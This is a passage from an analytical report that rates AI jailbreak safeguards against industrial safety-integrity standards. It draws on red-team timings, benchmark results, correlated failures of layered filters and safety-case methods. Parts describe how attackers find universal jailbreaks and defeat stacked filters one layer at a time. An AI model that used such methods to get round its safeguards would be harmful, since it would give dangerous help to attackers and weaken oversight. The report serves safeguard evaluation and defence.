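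A rate of 0.014 falls in the SIL 1 band for this set of attacks. About 98 exchanges got through, so the sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points if the exchanges were independent. But each person tried many versions of their own ideas, so the effective number of tests is smaller.

A more serious problem is that many of the 7,000 exchanges may not have been demands on the filter. An attack counted as a success only if the model's answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged it, so a harmless answer counted in the filter's favor even if the filter did nothing. In the earlier bounty sample, only about 14% of prompts got a harmful answer from a model with refusal training alone. If the same were true here, the 7,000 exchanges would contain about 980 demands and the probe would have missed one in ten of them, which is right at the limit for SIL 1.

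Attackers had also written these exchanges for other systems, so the test only shows how the probe handles old attacks. Attackers who could see the probe's responses would adapt to it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards for several leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. The forbidden information they obtained this way was about as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. The report draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

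AISI mainly measures how long an expert needs to jailbreak a system. The time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. Testers broke the first with a publicly known method but had to develop a new one for the second. If both systems took the same effort on average, chance would produce a 40-fold rise only about 2% of the time. The improvement is probably real, although AISI may have picked this pair because the contrast was striking.

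A single time gives much less information about the average. If we again assume a constant chance of success per hour, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere between 2.3 and 136 hours, at 90% confidence. If the average were seven hours, an equally skilled attacker would have a 10% chance of success after 44 minutes. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) called time a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones.

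Anthropic's bounty gave an average of at least 580 hours per jailbreak, while AISI's experts needed seven hours. The tests used different people and definitions of success, and possibly different systems, so both results could be right. But at an average rate of one jailbreak per 580 hours, a tester would succeed within seven hours only 1.2% of the time. An assessor choosing one figure for a determined attacker should use the experts' time.

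The institute's results also vary too much for a single rating to cover a company or even a model:

- **Topic.** One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, according to Davies.
- **Developer.** Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours.
- **Access.** If users can download a model's weights, they can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot repair a weakness afterwards.

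More capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. AISI attributes improvements in robustness mostly to the effort companies put into defences. This supports grading the development process as IEC 61508 does, at least in part, though it doesn't show what failure rate to expect from a given level of effort.

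### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to grade models' jailbreak resistance so that buyers could compare them. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft of the grading system that covers 39 text models. The testers sent 1,200 prompts about 12 kinds of harm, first without any attack and then in altered forms. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%.

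All 39 models have open weights, so the results mainly measure trained refusal and provide little evidence about commercial services' filters. Treated as failure rates, 20% and 40% are both too high for SIL 1. The grade limits shown in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* compare with the SIL bands as follows.

| Grade | Unsafe answers | Matching SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.1% | SIL 3 or better |
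| Very Good | 0.1% to 7.7% | SIL 2 or SIL 1 |
| Good | 7.7% to 23.1% | SIL 1 or none |
| Fair | 23.1% to 46.3% | none |
| Poor | above 46.3% | none |

No model got better than "Good" under attack, and 35 of the 39 got a lower grade than they did without an attack. "Good" only describes how a model compares with a reference model that was itself unsafe about 15% of the time, though a buyer could easily take it to mean a high standard.

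The AI judge's errors make even these figures uncertain. On a check set of attack prompts, it passed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If those rates held for all prompts, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would be judged unsafe 29.7% of the time and graded only "Fair". Three models had unsafe rates below 7.7% on the plain prompts, so the judge must raise far fewer false alarms there. Correcting the 40% unsafe rate under attack for both kinds of error would lower it to about 19%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not accurate enough for a final release, but argue that it is stable enough for grading.

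They also state that the grade does not measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The benchmark weights every attack technique equally, including some that barely work and that real attackers would drop. The average therefore understates what an attacker with the best technique could achieve.

*aiXamine* (2026), a newer benchmark, shows the same pattern in commercial models. It scores resistance to fixed jailbreaks separately from resistance to an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the model's responses. GPT-5 scored 98.8 out of 100 against one set of fixed jailbreaks and 75 against the adaptive attack. Grok 4.1 scored 99.1 and 38 on the same two tests. If the scores are the percentage of attacks resisted, Grok 4.1's failure rate was 0.9% against the fixed jailbreaks, which is in the SIL 2 band, and 62% against the adaptive attack.

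### Tests of the 2026 models

The broadest recent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The researchers combined 67 publicly known or adapted components into attacks, 1,000 at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains: cyberattacks, explosives and three categories of other weapons. They tested the models in June and July 2026 through the developers' own services, so the results include whatever filters each developer had in place.

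| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's choices were universal, compared with 6.3% of random choices. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. One person's experience improved the success rate by a factor of 12 to 26, which is direct evidence against treating all searchers as alike.

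A computer drew the random attacks from a defined population, an advantage most test sets lack. No successes in 1,000 draws means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations in that population are universal. But the population contains more than 100 million combinations, so if all were equally likely to be drawn, that bound would still allow 300,000 working jailbreaks. The 500 expert attacks don't support such a bound because they weren't a random sample.

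The automatic judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and about a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on only about 67% of them and would not count as universal. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses do not affect the comparison between models, which is plausible given how large the gaps between models are. The misses matter more for results of zero, which a single missed jailbreak would change.

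New versions were not always safer. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the newer model had as many as before, or more. A rating based on Grok 4.3 would therefore have understated Grok 4.5's safety in biology and overstated it in the domains where the number rose.

Finally, the study left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which the researchers expect to work best against the strongest models. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls its lower bound on cost "not a certificate of safety".

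AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain. The updates may have removed the weakness, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have been too weak to find what remained.

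Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, disagreed in the same way. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated AISI's reported attacks, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI then tried 1,500 attacks on the released GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. A developer could truthfully quote FAR.AI's result alone, so an assessor needs to ask who searched, for how long, and whether they could adapt their attacks.

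## Do two safeguards together earn a higher level?

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. A request for weapons advice may have to get past trained refusal, a probe and a separate classifier. If two filters each miss one demand in 100 and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The pair would be in the SIL 3 band, although each filter alone would fall just short of SIL 2.

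*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example of this argument for layered protection. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion. The paper then discusses failures that the techniques may share.

Multiplying the two PFDs also seems to save a lot of testing. At 95% confidence, supporting a PFD of 0.01 for one filter takes 299 clean tests, but supporting 0.0001 for the pair takes 29,956. Multiplying replaces nearly all of those tests with an assumption that the filters fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs. At 0.0001, an AI developer can avoid the assumption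 by testing the pair as a single system.

IEC 61508 gives limited credit for redundancy. If two elements have the same systematic capability and are sufficiently independent, the 2010 edition lets engineers treat them as a single element with a capability one grade higher. For random hardware failures, the standard uses a number called the beta factor to correct the product of the elements' failure probabilities.

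### The beta factor

Dirt in a gas pipe can jam two shutdown valves at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of one channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. If each channel has a PFD of p, then approximately:

PFD of the pair = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is roughly ten times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two channels' PFDs, and shared failures account for more than 90% of the total. Adding a second channel with the same β can't reduce the PFD by more than a factor of 1/β, here ten, however reliable the channels are.

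The 61508 Association's example is a high-pressure trip with two valves and a β of 10% for the valves. One valve assembly alone would have a PFD of about 0.0095. The pair has a PFD of 0.00105, of which about 0.00095 comes from shared failures. The group uses a β of 2% for the electronics. It says engineers typically take the most conservative values without evaluating them properly.

The other 0.0001 is also about a third higher than multiplication would give. The formula assumes that technicians test both valves at the same time, so both are most likely to be stuck just before the next test. Because the valves' chances of failure rise and fall together, joint failures are more common even when nothing disables both at once.

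Two identical copies of a filter have a β of 100% against a jailbreak. No established table gives β for two different filters, and the 2% and 10% used for hardware don't indicate what it would be.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Software engineers tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program, an approach called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a probability model of what happens when such programs fail together. The model uses a difficulty function θ(x), which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on demand x. For two programs that separate teams develop independently:

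- probability that one program fails = average of θ(x)
- probability that both fail = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The variance is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that both programs fail on the same demand is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities, even though neither team influenced the other. One program's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

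Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of harmful inputs defeat any given filter with probability 0.9, and the rest do so with probability 0.001. Each filter then misses about 1% of harmful inputs (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999). Two filters both miss about 0.8% (0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.0081), and adding more filters helps very little.

| Number of filters | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the hard 1% of inputs |
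|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0073 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0035 |

The second filter raises the risk reduction factor from 100 to only 123. In effect, β is 81%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose one filter struggles with ciphers and the other with fiction, each weakness covers a separate 1% of demands, and the miss rates are otherwise as before. The probability that both filters miss the same demand is then about 0.00002, a fifth of what independence would give. But the weaknesses stay separate only when people aren't looking for an overlap, and an attacker can write a story that contains a cipher.

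### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

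The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests, so running the two side by side would have gained nothing over running the better one alone. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

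About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis, not to the specification.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. They also say that several versions may still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy.

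Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that it would have to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. AI developers face a similar choice. If two filter teams share every new jailbreak they find, both filters improve but become more alike.

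### What a probe and a classifier share

Filters from one developer may have much more in common than the students' programs did. In the experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe and the external classifiers learned from the same distribution of data. The probe's training labels came from another Anthropic classifier, so the probe may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes.

The probe still added different information. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, its scores had a lower rank correlation with a small external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's gave the lowest attack success rate of the combinations tested, while averaging the two external classifiers' scores helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same attempts they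 used to test it, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and small classifier.

This is reasonable evidence that a filter that works differently adds more than another of the same kind. It doesn't provide a joint failure rate, because a rank correlation compares how two filters order all the attempts, and a joint failure depends only on the attempts that both score below their thresholds. Two invented cases with 10,000 harmful attempts, of which each filter misses its 100 lowest-scored, show how far apart the two measures can be:

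- If both filters miss the same 100 attempts and order the other 9,900 independently, the rank correlation is only about 0.03. The pair misses 1%, no better than one filter.
- If both filters give the same order except that one filter's lowest 100 are the other's next-lowest 100, the rank correlation is above 0.999. The pair misses nothing.

Developers who want a joint failure rate therefore have to count the demands that both filters miss at their actual thresholds.

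How the system connects the filters matters too. In Anthropic's production design, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, which receives nothing else. Suppose the probe fails to pass on 1% of demands and the final decision misses 1% of the rest (both figures are invented). The system then misses 1.99% of demands, because the misses add up instead of multiplying. The same happens in a plant where two valves must both close to stop the flow. This arrangement saves computation and limits false refusals, but it isn't redundancy in the sense of the beta factor. To keep misses low, the developer has to set the probe to pass on almost anything suspicious.

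### Counting joint misses

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out, and counted the actions that safeguards missed together. One safeguard was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

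| Pair | Missed by each alone | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time, which is equivalent to a β of roughly 50%. Those two judges came from the same company, but judges from different companies were not independent either.

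The pattern list did much better, probably because it does not use a language model. But there were only seven joint misses, so the true rate could be nearly twice the measured rate, and Yang does not claim to have shown that the two safeguards fail independently. The list also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set its patterns were not written for. A pattern list is too simple to be a good second safeguard against jailbreaks.

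Improving one safeguard does not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added patterns for cloud services to the list, its miss rate fell by as much as 20%, but the list caught no more of the actions that combinations of three judges had missed.

Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include one, in tests of seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B. They give the exact formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

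joint failure = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures, not between their scores. For two filters that each miss 1%, it gives:

| Correlation of failures | PFD of the pair | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 920 |
| 0.43 | 0.0044 | 230 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The pair reaches the SIL 3 band only if the correlation is below about 0.09. Yang's two judges had a correlation of about 0.43. If filters that miss only 1% of demands were equally correlated, which nobody has shown, the second filter would cut the PFD by little more than half.

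Much of the correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed found fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Some harmful requests were easier than others to get answered when no safeguards were in place. Among pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard, a separate guard classifier, accounting for these differences removed 71% of the association between safeguards. On a model with stronger refusal training, it removed only 34%.

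The researchers then attacked six of the safeguards together, again without the guard classifier. Attacks succeeded on 57% of harmful requests, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard. When tested separately, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests, so predicting the combined failure rate from those tests would have been too optimistic. This was a weak set, since most of the six did almost nothing on their own. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger member.

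Stacking also caused more false refusals than separate tests suggested. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, the model refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts under at least one of them. With all seven in place, it refused 83, including 23 it had not refused under any single safeguard. Developers therefore have to measure the false refusal rate, like the PFD, on the full stack.

Attackers can also defeat layers one at a time, as McKenzie and colleagues did in work that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite. In an invented example, each of two filters takes a skilled attacker 200 hours on average to beat, with a constant chance of success per hour. The attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt, and a method for beating one filter keeps working while the attacker tackles the other. Adding the second filter lowers the chance of a breach within 100 hours from 39% to 9%, but the chance within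 1,000 hours falls only from 99.3% to 96%. A developer can slow such an attack by giving the same refusal message whichever filter blocks the request.

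## How can a safeguard be justified without a failure probability?

Regulators licensed Sizewell B before anyone had run the large statistical test of its protection software. They relied on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. An AI developer could also use a safety case to justify a jailbreak filter. The developer would still have to measure how well the filter works, but could do so by how many hours an attacker needs to get past it instead of the share of demands it misses.

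### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume
2. list the safeguards, including those that control who has access and those that keep the others effective over time
3. collect evidence, such as red-team results and automated attacks, and have third parties gather or check it
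4. plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The first two steps resemble the specification that IEC 61511 requires for a plant. However, the institute sets no numerical target and lets the developer decide what counts as "sufficient", so two companies could follow every step and accept very different risks. The institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of how to connect test results to a decision.

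### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who argues that an assistant with safeguards keeps expected harm, such as deaths per year, below a threshold T. The argument considers novice attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts on which they spend more than two weeks. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant can't raise the risk past T in any other way, for example by helping experts. The evidence for this is expert assessment of capability tests.

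The developer trains the assistant to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours on any it finds.

To test these safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Members of a red team then try to get the model to answer them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from a model without safeguards.

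If each request needs its own trick, the curve climbs steadily. With a universal jailbreak, it might stay near zero for 100 hours and then jump to the full set within a day. Two red-teamers could therefore take the same total time, but their results would have very different implications for the next attacker.

Clymer and colleagues want any error in the test to overstate the risk. The red-teamers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, can start with the easiest requests, and earn more if they succeed. They own no shares in the developer, since shareholders might want the product to pass.

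Account bans need a separate test, because a banned red-teamer stops looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, instead of banning red-teamers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their time. A second red team estimates how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that this team cannot use. For example, if replacing an account took 10 hours, a red-teamer who triggered three bans would have 30 hours added.

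Retraining on new jailbreaks causes a similar problem. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the daily update, but the experts in the example judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests during the test.

### From hours to expected harm

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It starts from a simple product:

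expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

In symbols, R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The model uses three versions of p(t): p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with the safeguarded assistant.

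Experts estimate the first two. The red team's results supply the third, through the equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests a week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) weeks. Under the equation, the attacker reaches the same chance of success as without them, but E(r) weeks later.

The harm that the assistant adds, or uplift, is then U = R_post − R_none. The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre, but it should contain p_none under the paper's definitions. With p_pre, U would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one. Safeguards can only slow attackers down in this model, so the uplift would never be positive and any assistant would pass.

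### What four hours per request buys

All the numbers in this example are invented. A weapons project takes 12 weeks and 120 requests to an AI assistant. Safeguards add 4 hours to each request, or 480 hours in total. At 40 hours a week, that adds 12 weeks and brings the project to 24. Half of would-be attackers would be willing to spend 12 weeks on the project, a fifth would spend 24, and 8% would spend the 36 weeks it would take without any assistant.

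Suppose also that 20 people a year make an attempt. Those who finish have a 1% chance of success, those who give up have none, and each success kills 1,000 people.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers who would persist | Expected deaths per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 36 | 8% | 16 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 | 50% | 100 | 84 |
| Safeguards add 4 hours to every request | 24 | 20% | 40 | 24 |
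| One 100-hour search unlocks every request | 14.5 | 41% | 83 | 67 |

The safeguards in the third row cut expected deaths from 100 to 40. This is a risk reduction factor of 2.5, or a PFD of 0.4, which is well below the minimum factor of 10 for SIL 1, even though the project takes twice as long.

The result looks better if we count only the deaths added by the assistant, which fall from 84 to 24, a factor of 3.5. If attackers' willingness keeps falling by a factor of 2.5 with every 12 extra weeks, about 6.2 hours per request would reduce the added deaths by a factor of 10. By the same calculation, reducing total deaths by a factor of 10 would take about 10 hours per request, but the project would then take 42 weeks and attackers would do better without the assistant. The 16 deaths a year they would cause without it would remain however good the safeguards were, so total deaths could never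 fall by more than a factor of 6.25. A safety case has to specify whether it counts total or added deaths, and added harm is the fairer measure of a safeguard.

In the fourth row, a 100-hour search for a universal jailbreak adds only two and a half weeks to the project, and the risk reduction factor for total deaths drops to about 1.2. The 41% in that row assumes the same steady fall in willingness between 12 and 24 weeks. The safeguard gives no protection against someone who copies the jailbreak from a website.

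Fast repairs could restore much of the protection. At 10 requests over a five-day week, the attacker makes two a day. If the developer noticed and blocked each jailbreak within a day, the attacker would need 60 searches of 100 hours each, which would take 150 weeks. However, the developer would have to notice every jailbreak. An attacker could also save up questions and send them all on the day a jailbreak worked, although some later questions would depend on laboratory results that don't exist yet.

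### Re-testing and the one-month rule

The estimate goes out of date as more people look for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and lets it search social media and black markets, where novices might also find jailbreaks. If the uplift model predicts that risk will pass T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant.

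Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation. In the simulation, novices start attempts at random times, and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless on a chosen date. With the example's parameters, annual risk takes three months to rise above T, because a dangerous project takes time even with full help. A one-month response would therefore be fast enough.

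The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month limit begins when the developer identifies the growing risk. The red team therefore has about two months to discover the jailbreak, which could be difficult if an attacker keeps it private.

The lag also applies to the total risk, not to each attacker. In the worked example, somebody 20 weeks into a 24-week project has 20 requests left. With a universal jailbreak, those requests take two weeks instead of four, so they could finish before the developer's month ends. The rule allows some extra successes as long as the annual risk stays below T.

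The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This seems optimistic, because news that an assistant will now help with weapons could easily attract people who had not considered trying before.

### Limits of the argument

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, the model treats attempts as independent and assumes that novices will make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. They think a developer can choose each assumption so that it overstates the risk, but warn that too much caution could make the evaluations "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

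The method works poorly for harms that need few requests. If a cyberattack needed five answers and the safeguards added 4 hours of work to each, the total of 20 hours would deter few determined people. Such an attack could also be over long before a response that takes a month. The paper leaves harms that develop this quickly as an open problem.

Harms with many possible routes pose another difficulty because no set of requests is likely to represent every route. One proposal is to test a task that is unusually easy or close to harmless work. If the red team can't get help even with that task, attackers probably can't get help with harder ones either, but the developer would need evidence for this inference.

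Much of the case also depends on judgement. The evidence for several central claims, including that the requests are representative and the model's parameters are cautious, is "expert assessment". The red team can measure how long evasion takes, but not how many weeks a would-be terrorist would spend on a project. In the worked example, if 30% of attackers, rather than 20%, would persist for 24 weeks, the risk reduction factor for total deaths would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 without any change in the safeguards. The safety case avoids a PFD for the filter only by relying on an estimate of attackers' behaviour, which may be harder to check.

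Even so, the method is better than quoting red-team hours alone. The developer has to state how many hours would be enough and why, and a critic can replace any number in the model and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Grading a jailbreak once somebody finds it

A response rule also needs some way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. Each jailbreak gets points on four axes:

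- **Capability gain**: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- **Breadth**: how many different targets or types of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix it quickly. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, but the draft doesn't set a fixed ratio like the factor of ten between safety integrity levels.

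A CJS level describes how bad one discovered failure is. It doesn't describe how rarely failures occur, as a SIL does, though the two scales look a little alike. A filter with one known CJS-4 jailbreak may therefore be more or less reliable than a filter with twenty CJS-1 jailbreaks.

A jailbreak's severity can also change while the filter stays the same. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0. Severity can also rise, because a secret jailbreak gains points for discoverability once somebody publishes it.

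This makes sense for deciding what to fix first. It would make a PFD misleading, because a developer who counted only jailbreaks at CJS-3 or above as failures could report a lower one after competitors released more capable tools.

### Do any rules set a numerical target?

xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, did set one for a while. Its risk framework of August 2025 made deployment conditional on the model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, measured on an internal benchmark. The company's December framework, also xAI (2025), kept this limit.

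An answer rate below 0.05 would fall in the SIL 1 band if the benchmark matched real demands, and 59 tests without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence. But AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. This ambiguity alone could make the limit meaningless, because trained refusal performs much worse against jailbreaks than against plain requests. The LessWrong version adds that xAI did not say whether it had met the limit.

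The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 omits the limit. It adopts terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, xAI commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm, applying acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and releasing a model only if the risk is acceptable. These commitments are sensible, and estimating harm is closer than benchmark scoring to how a plant sets its targets. But the criteria aren't published, so an outsider can no longer check whether a model meets them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including xAI, so xAI's choices don't show what the others do.

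California's law on frontier AI, as quoted in xAI's December framework, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a threshold for severity but no tolerable frequency, so it doesn't imply a required PFD.

China's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), comes closer to a reliability target. Since 1 November 2025, it has required at least 90% of sampled model output to be free of 31 listed types of risk. A model that only just passes has a failure rate of 0.1, which narrowly misses SIL 1. The standard defines output as what the model produces before any further processing, so the 90% figure measures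 the model's training and excludes the effect of any output filter.

The standard also requires services to refuse questions that obviously seek illegal content. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, testers draw 300 questions from a bank of at least 500, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of 300 legitimate questions drawn from a second bank. Setting both limits is good practice because a service that refuses everything would fail the second test.

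A service that wrongly answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions barely passes. If the questions were a random sample of real demands, that result would support a failure rate below about 0.08 at 95% confidence, which is within SIL 1. But they are probably not a random sample, and they may overlap with the bank of risky questions that the standard suggests developers use to improve the model.

These figures have limited legal force. A sales catalogue lists the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as recommended rather than mandatory, but the standard's introduction says it supports the filing and registration of AI services. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the standard's 2024 predecessor set the criteria for a security assessment required by China's rules on generative AI. The American research centre that translated the standard doubts that China can enforce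 the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

### Safety engineers' objections

AI developers borrowed the safety case from older industries, but some safety engineers think they left out the most important part, which is justifying a system's safety by how it was designed. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should follow a system from its first design until it is taken out of service. Much of the AI work instead starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers also test their aircraft, but they justify flying them mainly by the decisions they made during design. The argument for using safety cases is that they have worked in such industries, so it is weak if developers leave out the methods that made them work.

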